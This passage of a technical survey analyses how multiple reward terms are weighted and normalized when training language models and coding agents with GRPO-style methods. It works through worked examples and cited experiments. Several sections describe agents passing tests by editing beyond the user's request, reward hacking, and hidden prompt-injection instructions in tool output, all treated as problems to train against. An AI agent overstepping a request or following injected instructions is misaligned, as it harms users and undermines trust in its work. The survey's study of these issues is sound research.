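HIPO standardizes each term within the group before applying $\lambda$. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, argue that standardizing first is essential. They say that under joint normalization, raising one multiplier also changes the balance among the other terms, because all the terms share a denominator that depends on every multiplier. Within a group this is not quite right, because dividing every term by the same denominator leaves the trade-off rate between any two other terms unchanged.

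Their experiments suggest a more serious problem with joint normalization, which is that a multiplier can't gradually reduce the penalty's effect once the agent meets the limit. When a simulated agent had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding lava, a fixed lava weight of only 0.01 was enough to drive lava contact almost to its minimum. This is probably because the weight cancels whenever only lava contact varies in a group. If each term is standardized first, a weight of 0.01 keeps the update small.

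They then trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan routes for a car. The multipliers had a target of 99% compliance with rules on collisions, drivable area and driving direction. The table gives the overall driving score on real scenes, which was 0.651 before reinforcement learning.

| Weights | Joint | Per-term |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, fixed | 0.445 | 0.490 |
| Tuned by hand, fixed | 0.463 | 0.623 |
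| Learned multipliers | 0.743 | 0.774 |

Replacing fixed weights with learned multipliers helped more than changing the normalization. A strict gate, which trained directly on a driving score that falls to zero if the car breaks any of the main rules, ended at 0.612, worse than either version with multipliers. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the loss of signal whenever the car breaks one rule. The multipliers did not fully enforce the limits on new scenes, where even the best version stayed within the drivable area only 92.8% of the time.

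An experiment on grade-school mathematics maximized brevity subject to limits on correctness, format and whole-number answers. The next table compares the share of correct answers.

| Model | Correctness limit | GDPO | Multipliers, joint | Multipliers, per-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 75% | 62.9% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 76.8% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

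The largest model's responses were also twice as long under per-term multipliers as under GDPO (257 tokens against 127), so part of its lead may come from weaker pressure to be brief. All versions missed the correctness limit on the test problems, though they met it in training.

In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a multiplier $\lambda$ under joint normalization to keep the average response within a budget of $B$ tokens. A response of length $L$ loses $\lambda(L-B)/B$ if it exceeds the budget and nothing otherwise. To keep correctness the priority, they cap $\lambda$ at $B/(L_{\max}-B)$, where $L_{\max}$ is the longest response allowed. With a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 1. At that cap, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens scores 0, the same as a wrong answer within the budget, and any shorter correct answer scores more.

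*LACONIC* cut one 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses from 5,176 to 2,462 tokens, while accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. Ordinary GRPO with the same 4,000-token maximum reached 48.4% accuracy with responses of 3,484 tokens. The cap does not help when every answer is wrong, because any positive $\lambda$ then cancels out. *AP-GRPO* (2026), a method for reconstructing impaired speech, first normalizes the two terms separately, then applies both a gate and a multiplier.

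### Which term gates which

The order changes the reward in the bug-fix example. A task gate could give a reward of $T(1+J)$, so that the judge's score counts only if the tests pass. An intent gate could give $T+J$ only if the rollout makes no edits outside the request.

| Rollout | Task gate | Intent gate |
|---|---|---|
| One-line fix | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Working fix with 60 extra lines | 1.4 | 0 |
| Small edit that misses the bug | 0 | 0.7 |

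Both gates give the one-line fix the highest reward. If the model can't yet find that fix, the task gate trains it to do more than the user asked for, while the intent gate trains it to stay within the request even if it fails the task. HERO, VeriGate and the conditional length reward are task gates, while RLMR gates on the user's explicit constraints. HIPO ranks the operator's rules above the user's request, so it protects user intent only where the system prompt allows it.

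An intent gate needs a second term that rewards finishing the task, because a model that does nothing usually breaks no rules. When Chen and colleagues trained a Llama model only on the system prompt, its compliance in conflicts rose from 0.61 to 0.85, but its score for serving the user fell from 0.35 to 0.21.

A limit on average behavior protects less than a gate on each rollout. The grid agent learned to use up its 1% allowance of lava contact when doing so helped it reach the goal. Using up an allowance is acceptable when the limit is on response length, but a coding agent trained the same way could learn to delete a user's file in 1% of attempts. With an average limit, careful behavior on easy prompts can also offset violations on hard ones.

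A strict gate provides no training signal when no rollout meets the first condition. With a task gate, the model learns nothing about user intent from problems it can't solve. RLMR discards groups in which every response breaks a constraint, which removes 43% of groups of eight if 90% of responses break one. *What Broke & Why* credits a correctness gate with stopping reward hacking but warns that the gate fails if responses almost never pass it.

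Gates also magnify errors in the check that controls them. If HERO's verifier rejects a correct answer, no reward-model score can raise it above the accepted answers. In RLMR, one wrong flag can push the best response below the group average. If the checker wrongly flags seven of eight equally good responses, the remaining one gets an advantage of +2.65.

The thresholds also need tuning. HERO worked best with a range of 0.05 when training on easily verified problems and 0.1 on mixed ones. Girgis and colleagues chose a different correctness limit for each model size to keep it within the model's ability. If a model can't meet the limit, the limit's multiplier keeps growing, which they warn can stall progress on every other constraint.

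## How developers set and normalize weights in practice

Developers combined several scores well before GRPO became common. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness. It used the safety score for prompts or responses that looked unsafe and the helpfulness score for the rest, then rescaled the chosen score. Because the two scores weren't added together, a response's helpfulness couldn't make up for its being unsafe. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), OpenAI added weighted scores for individual rules to a helpfulness score, and fitted the weights to example comparisons so that the combined score ranked the responses correctly.

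### Fitting weights to rankings

Fitting lets a developer state which responses should rank higher and leaves the weights to a calculation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, skip the fitting and compute the weights from the ratings themselves. (They list OpenAI's method under uniform weighting, although OpenAI fitted a separate weight for each rule.) Their reward model rates each response on ten safety rules, such as avoiding stereotypes, and rule $k$ gets the weight

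$$w_k=\frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{-H_l/\tau}}.$$

Here $H_k$ is the entropy of the rule's ratings over the training data. It is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. The constant $\tau$, normally 2, controls how much the weights differ. With $\tau = 2$ and a five-point scale, a rule whose ratings are all equally common would get 45% of the weight of a rule that gives every response the same rating.

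Li and colleagues chose entropy because, across about 70,000 pairs of responses, rules with higher entropy agreed less often with people about which response was better. The correlation was −0.93 across the ten rules. On the safety part of RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, their weights reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for equal weights. Most of the gain came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%.

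With a different starting model, the gain over equal weights was larger, at 83.1% against 77.7%. Random weights scored 80.6% there, so more than half of that gain did not require entropy. Li and colleagues tested only reward models and did not train a language model on the weighted score.

Low entropy is also an imperfect sign of reliability. A rule whose ratings are all the same has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, although it can't be used to rank responses. SAW, the adaptive method from He and colleagues, does roughly the opposite of ENCORE, giving more weight to scores that vary more relative to their mean. Neither entropy nor the standard deviation shows whether variation comes from real differences or from noise.

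Weights chosen for ranking responses apply to the raw scores, so per-term normalization can change their ratio. Suppose two rules have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and their scores have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.05 in a group. Joint normalization keeps the ratio of 0.6 to 0.4. If the developer passes the two scores separately to a trainer that standardizes each one, the coefficients on the raw scores become 2 (0.6/0.3) and 8 (0.4/0.05), and the second rule counts four times as much as the first.

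### What developers disclose

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes a reward for a coding agent in which the all-or-nothing test score has the highest weight. Six penalties apply whether or not the agent succeeds. They cover repeated text, garbled characters, failed tool calls, tool calls in the wrong place, repeated calls within a round and too many parallel calls. A failed attempt can still earn partial credit for finding the right files and passing some tests.

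Giving success the highest weight does not guarantee that a successful rollout scores higher than a failed one, so the values of the weights are more informative than their ranking. Suppose the weights were 1 for success and 0.6 for each kind of partial credit. A failed rollout that found the right files and passed 90% of the tests would earn 0.6 + 0.54 = 1.14, more than the 1 for success. To rule this out, the weight on success must exceed the largest possible partial credit plus the largest total penalty a successful rollout could incur.

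Partial credit can also reward an agent for doing nothing, as CROCODIL's reward does. If the pass rate includes tests that the original code already passes, an agent that changes nothing earns credit.

Developers set some trade-offs within a single reward term. The KwaiKAT team scores file search with $F_2$, a formula that combines precision (the share of retrieved files that are relevant) with recall (the share of relevant files retrieved) and gives more weight to recall. If a fix involves two files, retrieving both along with eight irrelevant ones scores 0.56, the same as retrieving one of the two and nothing else.

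The team trained the judge model, which checks each rollout against a rubric, with a reward equal to the share of real violations it found, minus $\lambda$ for each false accusation. If a rollout has four real violations, finding one more adds 0.25, so with $\lambda=0.25$, flagging a doubtful case raises the expected reward only if the judge is more likely to be right than wrong. A higher $\lambda$ would make the judge more cautious and lower the coding agent's average penalty, even if the agent's reward weights stayed the same.

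The rubric covers how the agent diagnoses and reproduces the fault, checks the fix and carries out the work. It has no dimension specifically for staying within the user's request. The team addresses that more directly when selecting rollouts as training examples, by scoring how faithfully the agent followed the specification and how small its patch was.

The team's choice of PPO also affects what the weights mean, because PPO does not divide rewards by a group's standard deviation and lets the team penalize a bad tool call at the turn where it happened. The team developed this reward along with new training data and a more reliable test environment, so the benchmark results don't show how much any one term or weight contributed.

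Coding research commonly prioritizes test results over other reward signals. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that most used fixed reward schedules. It recommends making test results the main reward for code that can run and treating other signals as secondary. Where tests are unavailable or unreliable, it suggests a weighted sum of normalized scores. The review excluded papers that used a plain success signal without analyzing it, so it may overstate how often developers combine rewards.

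Research papers sometimes publish every weight, as Hu and colleagues did for their seven coding rewards, but software recipes often leave the weights at their defaults. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* gives settings for reproducing published methods in TRL, its training library. Its recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lists an accuracy reward and a format reward without setting weights, so each gets the default weight of 1. The recipe omits the language-consistency reward mentioned in the same entry, so it doesn't fully record how DeepSeek trained the model.

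### Library defaults

According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, TRL uses joint normalization by default, so the weights multiply the raw scores. Setting `multi_objective_aggregation` to `normalize_then_sum` switches to GDPO's method, in which the weights multiply the standardized scores. With the default method, developers can use `scale_rewards` to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch or to skip the division.

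Other libraries leave more of the choice to the developer. The *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* page of NVIDIA's NeMo-RL documentation lists GRPO, GDPO and Reinforce++ as ways to compute advantages. The verl library defaults to the advantage method normally used with PPO, so users have to select GRPO explicitly, as described in its *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* page. They can also add their own method.

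Two runs labeled "GRPO" may compute advantages differently. In rLLM, a library that can run on top of verl, dividing by the standard deviation is optional, and another setting determines whether rLLM or verl computes the advantages. If a paper mentions only GRPO, readers therefore can't tell whether its software divided by the standard deviation.

Libraries also differ in how they average over tokens. GRPO originally averaged within each rollout first, which gave long and short rollouts equal influence. By default, verl averages over all tokens, so a rollout with 4,000 tokens counts ten times as much as one with 400. If rollouts in which a coding agent oversteps tend to be longer, this default strengthens the update against them without any change to the reward weights.

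### Where the weight is applied

A developer can reduce a penalty to a fifth of its size by returning −0.2 instead of −1 from the scoring function, or by giving the term a weight of 0.2 in the trainer. The two methods are equivalent under joint normalization, but under per-term normalization, only the weight in the trainer has an effect.

NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's library for building training environments, creates a similar risk. NVIDIA notes that developers commonly make the total reward a weighted sum of scores. GRPO uses that total, while GDPO uses the separate scores. If a developer applies the weights only when computing the total, switching to GDPO drops them unless the trainer applies them again.

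The average total reward is a poor guide to which terms still influence training. NVIDIA's weather-query example simply adds its three scores, and in the sample results the total averages 2.6: 0.8 for the right call, 1.0 for valid arguments and 0.8 for format. Valid arguments provide more than a third of that reward, but because every rollout gets full marks for them, the term has no effect on the update, whether the scores are normalized before or after they are added.

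TRL records the mean and standard deviation of each reward term, which helps developers spot a term that has stopped varying. It also reports the share of samples in groups where every rollout got the same combined reward. This share can stay low even when the test term is saturated, because rollouts that all pass the tests still get different rewards if the judge scores them differently.

### Missing and constant scores

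A reward function in TRL can return no score when it does not apply, such as a math check on a coding problem. Hugging Face says TRL then leaves that term out for that rollout. In a weighted sum, this has the same effect as scoring the term zero. This does no harm if the term is missing for the whole group. But if a judge fails on only one rollout, that rollout is in effect scored zero, which may be the worst possible rating, or may mean no violation if the term is a penalty.

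In an example in Hugging Face's documentation, a mismatched label accidentally leaves some prompts without a score. The programming prompts are labeled "code", but their scoring function checks for "coding" and returns nothing. The math function also skips these prompts, so they have no reward at all. In the TRL 0.18 code that Liu and colleagues reproduce, the rewards for such rollouts all sum to zero and produce no reward-driven update.

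Their GDPO code replaces missing scores with zero before standardizing each term. The next table shows what can happen in the earlier group of eight bug-fix attempts if the judge fails to score one of the passing attempts it would have given 0.8. Both terms have a weight of 1, and the per-term figures leave out GDPO's batch step.

| Rollout | Joint | Per-term |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass, judge 0.8 | +1.53 | +1.82 |
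| Tests pass, judge 0.6 | +1.09 | +1.00 |
| Tests pass, judge score missing | −0.22 | −1.45 |
| Tests fail, judge 0.8 | −0.65 | −0.18 |
| Tests fail, judge 0.6 | −1.09 | −1.00 |

If its score had not been missing, the affected rollout would have had one of the highest advantages in the group under both rules. Without that score, joint normalization still ranks it above the failures, but per-term normalization ranks it last. Developers would avoid this by leaving the missing value out of the mean and standard deviation and counting the rollout as average on that term.

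A term on which all rollouts score the same contributes nothing, so the code doesn't need to handle it separately. Both versions of the code add a constant of 0.0001 to the standard deviation, which also shrinks differences between scores, but substantially only when they are very small. A judge term with a standard deviation of 0.00001 keeps 9% of the size it would have without the constant, while one with a standard deviation of 0.001 keeps 91%. The constant therefore does little to protect against a noisy judge whose scores differ in the third decimal place.

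### Changing one setting

Changing one TRL setting can alter the balance between tests and user intent even if the weights stay the same. Suppose the tests have a weight of 1 and a judge of user intent has a weight of 0.5. The judge gives half the rollouts 0.6 and half 0.8, independently of the tests. Four of eight rollouts pass the tests in half of the groups, and all eight pass in the other half. The table shows how much each difference between two rollouts changes the advantage.

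| Setting | Pass instead of fail, mixed group | Judge score 0.2 higher, mixed group | Judge score 0.2 higher, all-pass group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.99 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Divide by batch standard deviation | 2.29 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| No division | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Normalize, then sum (GDPO) | 2.31 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

By default, the judge's preference is worth a tenth of a pass in a mixed group but as much as a pass in a group where every rollout passes. Dividing by the batch standard deviation, or not dividing at all, keeps it at a tenth in both kinds of group. GDPO makes it worth half a pass in both. The default might suit a developer who wants the judge mainly to break ties between working solutions, but not one who wants its preference to count for the same fraction of a pass on every prompt.

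Changing the order could affect published setups such as Hugging Face's recipe for DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The recipe adds a length penalty that grows from 0 to −1 over the last 4,096 tokens of a 20,480-token limit. Suppose half of 16 answers are correct, and one correct answer runs 41 tokens into the penalty zone, which lowers its reward by 0.01. Under the default order, its advantage is +0.98, close to that of the other correct answers. Under per-term normalization, its advantage is −2.87 before the batch step, while each wrong answer's is −0.74. The update would then discourage the slightly long correct answer more strongly than a wrong one.

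The same recipe excludes responses cut off at the length limit from the loss, so the full length penalty they receive can't make them less likely. The penalty can still affect the other rollouts if the software includes cut-off responses when it calculates the group's mean reward. The penalty acts directly only on long responses that finish before the limit.

### Four failed runs

Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives a rare account of failed attempts to normalize each reward term separately. The project trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward had five terms: answer accuracy, grounding in the retrieved text, search cost, redundancy and a penalty for certain actions.

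Verma calls the method GDPO (Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization) and distinguishes it from Liu and colleagues' method, which has the same initials. The four runs, G1 to G4, ended as follows.

| Run | Approach | Outcome | Verma's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Five separate terms | Failed | Normalization diluted the signal |
| G2 | Terms for search strategy | Crashed or became unstable | The terms conflicted |
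| G3 | Strategy terms behind a gate | Ran out of memory near step 213 without learning | Technical problems and no gain |
| G4 | A budget for the added value of each term | No learning by about step 250 | Normalization diluted the accuracy signal |

None of them beat an earlier run that added the terms into one reward and used a gate to make the other terms depend on correctness. Verma concludes that developers should gate secondary terms on correctness instead of normalizing them alongside accuracy.

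The formulas only partly support the explanation for the failures, which is that the five terms were correlated, so their separately normalized signals partly canceled. Terms that rise together reinforce each other, and only opposing terms cancel. Suppose accuracy and grounding have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of −0.5 with the score for low cost. With equal weights, the cost term would lose its influence, while accuracy's correlation with the advantage would be 0.71, higher than the 0.58 it would have if the three terms were independent.

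Dilution is easier to explain by the number of terms. With five uncorrelated terms of equal weight, per-term normalization gives accuracy only 20% of the influence. Raising the accuracy weight from 1 to 4 would give it 80%, since influence grows with the square of the weight. A run with a higher accuracy weight would help show whether the fault lay with per-term normalization or with weights that were too even. Verma's description also doesn't include a batch step. Its absence could be another cause, since Liu and colleagues sometimes saw training fail without one.

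The runs also differed in their reward terms as well as their normalization, and some added mini-batching and other adjustments. G3's memory failure is not evidence for or against its reward. Verma gives no accuracy figures for the four runs and lists the best point of G1 and G2 as not measured.

The successful run is an uncertain benchmark too. It also used Clip-Cov, which limits updates on the tokens that most reduce the variety of the model's outputs. The run's best reported accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, was 66.7%, measured on only about 36 questions. Two later evaluations with 500 questions gave 44.0% and 55.6%. Verma presents the drop as a warning about small tests.

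The four runs are weak evidence for the gate, because G3 had one and still did not learn. Verma bases the case for it mainly on other runs in the project. In the failed runs, the number of search and reading steps per attempt rose sharply about 15 training steps before the reward fell, which may be a useful warning sign. Verma suggests saving the model and intervening when that number exceeds 1.5 times its usual level, though the threshold comes from this one project.

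## Evidence on user intent against task completion

User intent and task completion conflict most sharply when a rollout passes the tests by going against the user's wishes. If that rollout gets a positive advantage, training makes the behavior more likely. The formulas can be used to calculate how much weight on intent would prevent this, but the published experiments provide only indirect evidence about the conflict.

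### The break-even weight on intent

Suppose a share $p$ of the rollouts in a group pass the tests, and one of them has a judge score $d$ below the group's average. Its test score is $1-p$ above average, so under joint normalization its advantage is proportional to $w_T(1-p)-w_J d$. Setting the advantage to zero gives the break-even weight, above which the optimizer makes the rollout less likely:

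$$\text{joint: }\ \frac{w_J}{w_T}=\frac{1-p}{d},\qquad\quad \text{per-term: }\ \frac{w_J}{w_T}=\frac{\sigma_J}{d}\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

Here $\sigma_J$ is the standard deviation of the judge's scores in the group. In the earlier group of eight bug-fix attempts, half pass, and both $d$ and $\sigma_J$ are 0.1. The break-even weight on intent is therefore 5 times the test weight under joint normalization, and equal to the test weight under per-term normalization. The joint figure also applies to Dr. GRPO, DVAO and CorrGRPO, and the per-term figure applies to GDPO.

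If the judge's standard deviation narrows to 0.01 and $d$ shrinks with it, the joint figure rises to 50, while the per-term figure stays at 1. Setting the weight to 50 from the start would cause two problems. The tests would have only 1% of the influence while the standard deviation was still 0.1, and a judging error of 0.02 would offset a failed test after the standard deviation narrowed. Per-term normalization with equal weights also has the second problem.

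The break-even weight also depends on how hard the prompt is. The table compares it with the weight at which the same rollout ties with a careful failure, which fails the tests but has the better judge score. The table assumes large groups in which the judge's scores are 0.1 above or below the average, independently of the test results.

| Pass rate | Joint: advantage is zero | Joint: ties with a careful failure | Per-term: advantage is zero | Per-term: ties with a careful failure |
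|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 5 | 0.33 | 1.7 |

With a fixed weight of 2 under joint normalization, training would discourage passing a task against the user's wishes on easy prompts but reinforce it on the other two kinds. An agent probably also oversteps most often on hard prompts, because it has few other ways to pass them.

The break-even weights under joint normalization are large because the judge's scores span a narrow range. A pass-or-fail check of whether the rollout stayed within the request needs much less weight. If half the rollouts pass the tests and 90% stay within the request, the break-even weight is 0.56 under joint normalization and 0.33 under per-term normalization.

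### Instructions the user did not give

Hu and colleagues trained agents on a similar conflict. The agents carry out a user's task with software tools while an attacker hides instructions in the tools' output. One reward is 1 if the agent completes the user's task, the other is 1 if the attacker's goal is not achieved, and both have equal weight. The researchers trained the agents in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for such attacks, and used Agent Security Bench (ASB) to test them on tasks from outside the training data. All figures below are percentages.

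| Model | Training | AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | AgentDojo: successful attacks | ASB: tasks completed without attack | ASB: tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 14.6 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| | Joint | 66.9 | 0 | 21.8 | 9.8 |
| | CorrGRPO | 84.4 | 1.5 | 26.0 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 30.5 | 11.3 | 64.8 | 47.0 |
| | Joint | 80.0 | 0.3 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
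| | CorrGRPO | 83.1 | 1.3 | 59.8 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 32.3 | 19.5 | 60.0 | 51.5 |
| | Joint | 77.2 | 2.1 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
| | CorrGRPO | 75.1 | 1.5 | 70.0 | 61.8 |

On AgentDojo, both scores improved for every model under both rules, so the agents rarely had to sacrifice one for the other. An agent can usually do what the user asked and ignore the injected text. But in the bug-fix example, overstepping may be the only way the model has found to pass.

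The equal weights were also above the break-even point for a typical group. With two 0-or-1 scores, a rollout that completes the task but lets the attack succeed gets a negative advantage whenever the group's completion and resistance rates add up to more than 100%. The two rates already exceeded that total for all three models before training.

The experiment does not show which normalization handles the conflict better, because it includes no run with per-term normalization, and CorrGRPO differs from joint normalization only in the size of the updates.

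The 7-billion-parameter model's results on ASB suggest that joint training can reduce task completion on new tasks. Without an attack, the model completed fewer than half as many tasks as it had before joint training. It completed more tasks under attack than without one, so excessive caution alone can't explain the drop. The reward covered attacked rollouts, so the model may have overfit to that setting.

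### Quality against length, helpfulness against safety

In an instruction-following test, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model's rating with a length score. The length score is 1 if a response is within 10% of the length of a reference answer, and falls as the lengths diverge further. The two terms conflict because the reward model tends to rate longer responses higher.

| Model | Rule | Reward-model rating | Length score |
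|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | 5.55 | 0.42 |
| | Joint | 5.81 | 0.36 |
| | No division | 6.24 | 0.34 |
| | Per-term | 5.51 | 0.44 |
| Llama | Before training | 5.26 | 0.42 |
| | Joint | 5.56 | 0.37 |
| | No division | 5.90 | 0.34 |
| | Per-term | 5.28 | 0.42 |

Ichihara and colleagues consider it best to stay close to the original model when two important rewards conflict. Per-term normalization did this, but its scores were almost the same as the original model's before training.

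Neither term measures user intent, though the reward model probably comes closer because it was trained on human preferences. Per-term normalization removed nearly all of the reward model's gain. In the translation runs, however, it protected accuracy, which the user needed most. Per-term normalization strengthens the term with the smaller spread, so it helps user intent only if that term is the intent score.

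In *GD2PO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models on a more familiar pair of goals, helpfulness and harmlessness, with a separate reward model rating each goal. They compared joint normalization with GDPO, then tested the models on three sets of prompts, using the same two reward models to score the responses.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO scored higher on both usefulness and harmlessness on all three sets, and the overall average rose from 5.43 to 5.60. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the average was 5.76 under both normalization rules. GDPO made the Llama model slightly more useful and slightly less harmless on each set, by 0.02 to 0.08 points. Neither reward measures whether a response finished a task.

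### Agents trained on user preferences

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added users' preferences directly to an agent's reward in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*. They trained a 36-billion-parameter model on software and research tasks, and made the prompts vague so that the agent often needed to ask questions. A language model played users with different preferences about those questions. For example, one user accepts only multiple-choice questions, and another wants no questions.

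The reward adds three terms:

- A task score for finding the right code or answer.
- A term for the user's effort, with a bonus of 0.05 if all questions are easy to answer, and penalties of 0.1 or 0.5 for each harder one.
- A preference term, with a bonus of 0.05 for full compliance and penalties that depend on the preference. Asking a user who wants no questions costs a full point.

Sun and colleagues limit the total reward to the range from 0 to 1 before joint normalization. If a rollout earns the full task score of 1, the total is already at its maximum, so bonuses have no effect. If the task score is 0, penalties cannot lower the total below 0, so a failed rollout that annoys the user loses at most its bonuses. The penalties therefore act mainly on successful rollouts. A one-point penalty for a violation cancels a success almost completely, so this reward does not favor finishing the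 task against the user's wishes.

The next table shows the effect of removing reward terms. The preference score is the share of sessions in which the agent followed the user's preference, counting only those in which it asked something.

| Training reward | Code search: task score | Code search: preference score | Research: task score | Research: preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 69.1 | 18.2 | 64.8 |
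| Task only | 56.8 | 57.4 | 25.5 | 48.2 |
| Task and effort | 55.5 | 47.3 | 26.6 | 55.5 |
| All three terms | 56.3 | 89.3 | 26.6 | 76.9 |

Training on the task alone made the agent worse at following preferences than it was before training. When the user wanted questions in JSON, compliance fell from about 100% to 30% in the run without the preference term. Adding the other terms barely changed task scores, which fell by half a point in code search and rose by a point in research.

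The small loss in task completion is unsurprising, because most of the preferences concern how the agent asks questions, and a question's format doesn't affect how informative it is. The user who wants no questions is an exception, since a vague prompt may be impossible to solve without asking. But the preference score leaves out sessions without questions, so it can't credit the agent for respecting that wish.

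In a study, 33 programmers rated the trained agent 3.75 overall and the original model 3.45, although the two fixed almost the same share of issues (71% and 70%). Participants still complained that the trained agent sometimes over-engineered fixes and changed behavior unnecessarily. The preference term covered the conversation but not the scope of the edits, so the reward did not directly discourage this.

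*RLVP* (2026) also reports that agents trained on outcomes alone solved their tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode, and that adding a penalty brought violations close to zero while task success stayed high. The rules, such as not calling a customer outside business hours, did not affect the outcome, so the agents could obey them without giving up success.

Sun and colleagues did not test a different normalization. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *From Correctness to Preference*. They trained personal assistants on one reward for general task quality and another for a particular user's preferences, and varied only how they computed the advantage. A judge scored the assistants out of 5 on three measures.

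| Advantage rule | Personalization | Proactivity | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3.93 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Per-term | 3.90 | 3.37 | 3.60 |
| Per-term with user history | 4.23 | 3.48 | 3.84 |

Switching from GRPO to per-term normalization made almost no difference, and the personalization score fell slightly. The gain came from a third rule, which divides the preference score by its standard deviation for that user over past training steps instead of its standard deviation within the group. This keeps the trade-off rate steadier from prompt to prompt and avoids magnifying tiny differences.

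The third rule also stops the baseline for preference scores from falling far below the user's usual average. Suppose a user's scores average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the rule lets the baseline drop by at most one standard deviation, to 0.7. If every rollout in a group scores 0.5, each gets a preference advantage of −2, whereas every rule discussed earlier would give zero. Comparing rollouts with a user's history can therefore discourage a violation that the model commits every time.

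The two rewards in this experiment do not seem to conflict much. Removing the task-quality reward lowered personalization to 3.77, about as much as removing the preference reward did (3.75).

None of these experiments directly measures how normalization affects the choice between finishing a task and respecting the user's wishes. A direct test would need prompts where the model often has to go beyond the user's request to finish the task, a separate measure of whether it did so, and training runs that differ only in normalization.

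Some evaluations also decide in advance whether the task or the user's preference takes priority. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personalized robots, puts the original task first when the two conflict, and it counts a satisfied preference only if the task succeeds. The paper states that these conventions do not test whether a robot notices a conflict or knows when to ask.

### Dropping rollouts whose terms disagree

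GD2PO, the method proposed in the helpfulness and safety experiments, removes conflicting rollouts from training. It standardizes each term within the group, as GDPO does. Its "hard" filter then drops every rollout that is above average on one term and below average on another. A softer version keeps a rollout if enough of its signal survives the cancellation:

$$\frac{\bigl|\sum_k w_k z_{k,i}\bigr|}{\sum_k \lvert w_k z_{k,i}\rvert}>\tau.$$

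The ratio is 1 when all terms agree and 0 when they cancel completely. Both versions also scale down each prompt's update according to the share of rollouts they keep. *GD2PO* argues that opposing signals cancel and dilute the useful ones, so training should concentrate on rollouts whose terms agree.

The hard filter discards the most important evidence about user intent. It drops a rollout that passes the tests against the user's wishes, because that rollout is above average on task completion and below average on user intent. It also drops a rollout that respects the user's wishes but fails the tests. Whether a rollout is above or below average on a term does not depend on the weights, so the developer can no longer set a priority between these two cases. With the threshold of 0.8 used for helpfulness and safety, the softer filter would keep both rollouts in the balanced group of eight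 only if one weight were more than nine times the other.

In the earlier group of eight rollouts, four pass, and one of those four edits a file outside the request. GDPO with equal weights gives this violation the lowest advantage in the group. The hard filter drops the violation and all four failures, so training still makes the three careful passes more likely but no longer directly discourages the violation. If all eight rollouts pass, the filter keeps the violation, because a term that does not vary counts as neutral.

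The reported gains are small but mostly consistent. On helpfulness and safety, the hard filter raised GDPO's average from 5.76 to 5.81 with one model and from 5.60 to 5.70 with the other. In tool calling with rewards for correctness and length, it beat the better of GDPO and joint normalization by 1.3 to 1.7 points, but the standard deviations over five runs were 1.6 to 5.0 points. Correctness and long reasoning may also be an easier test for the filter than intent and completion, because dropping the remaining disagreements loses little once nearly every response is long enough.

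### Recovering comparisons from dropped rollouts

*GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined which rollouts this filter discards in tool calling. Its figures for two reward terms (correctness and length) and for three (correctness, length and format) suggest that the filter removes many useful rollouts.

| Measure | Two terms | Three terms |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped responses that match the correct tool calls | 23.2% | 27.3% |
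| Dropped responses with a clear comparison to another response | 88.4% | 86.7% |
| Filter decisions that change when the group grows from 4 to 64 | 16.2% | 27.1% |
| Filter decisions that change with different companions, group of 4 | 9.2% | 15.9% |

A comparison between two responses is clear if one is at least as good on every reward term and better on at least one. This is called Pareto dominance. Pareto dominance depends only on the two responses, but the filter's decision depends on the group average, so the same response can pass in one group and fail in another.

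GPDPO (Group Pareto-Dominance Policy Optimization) keeps the filter but adds a loss for pairs that involve a dropped response. For each pair, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[u(y_w)-u(y_l)]\bigr),$$

where $y_w$ is the better response, $y_l$ the worse one, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. The quantity $u$ measures how much more likely the model has become to write a response since sampling it, as an average log-ratio per token. Minimizing the loss raises the better response relative to the worse one.

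With two reward terms, the smaller model trained with GPDPO answered 65.0% of 597 test questions correctly and the larger answered 66.0%, compared with 62.5% and 64.7% for GD2PO. With three terms, the models scored 63.3% and 65.3% with GPDPO, compared with 62.5% and 63.3% with GD2PO. GPDPO's leads are between 5 and 15 questions. Each result comes from one evaluation of one selected run, so chance may account for some of these leads.

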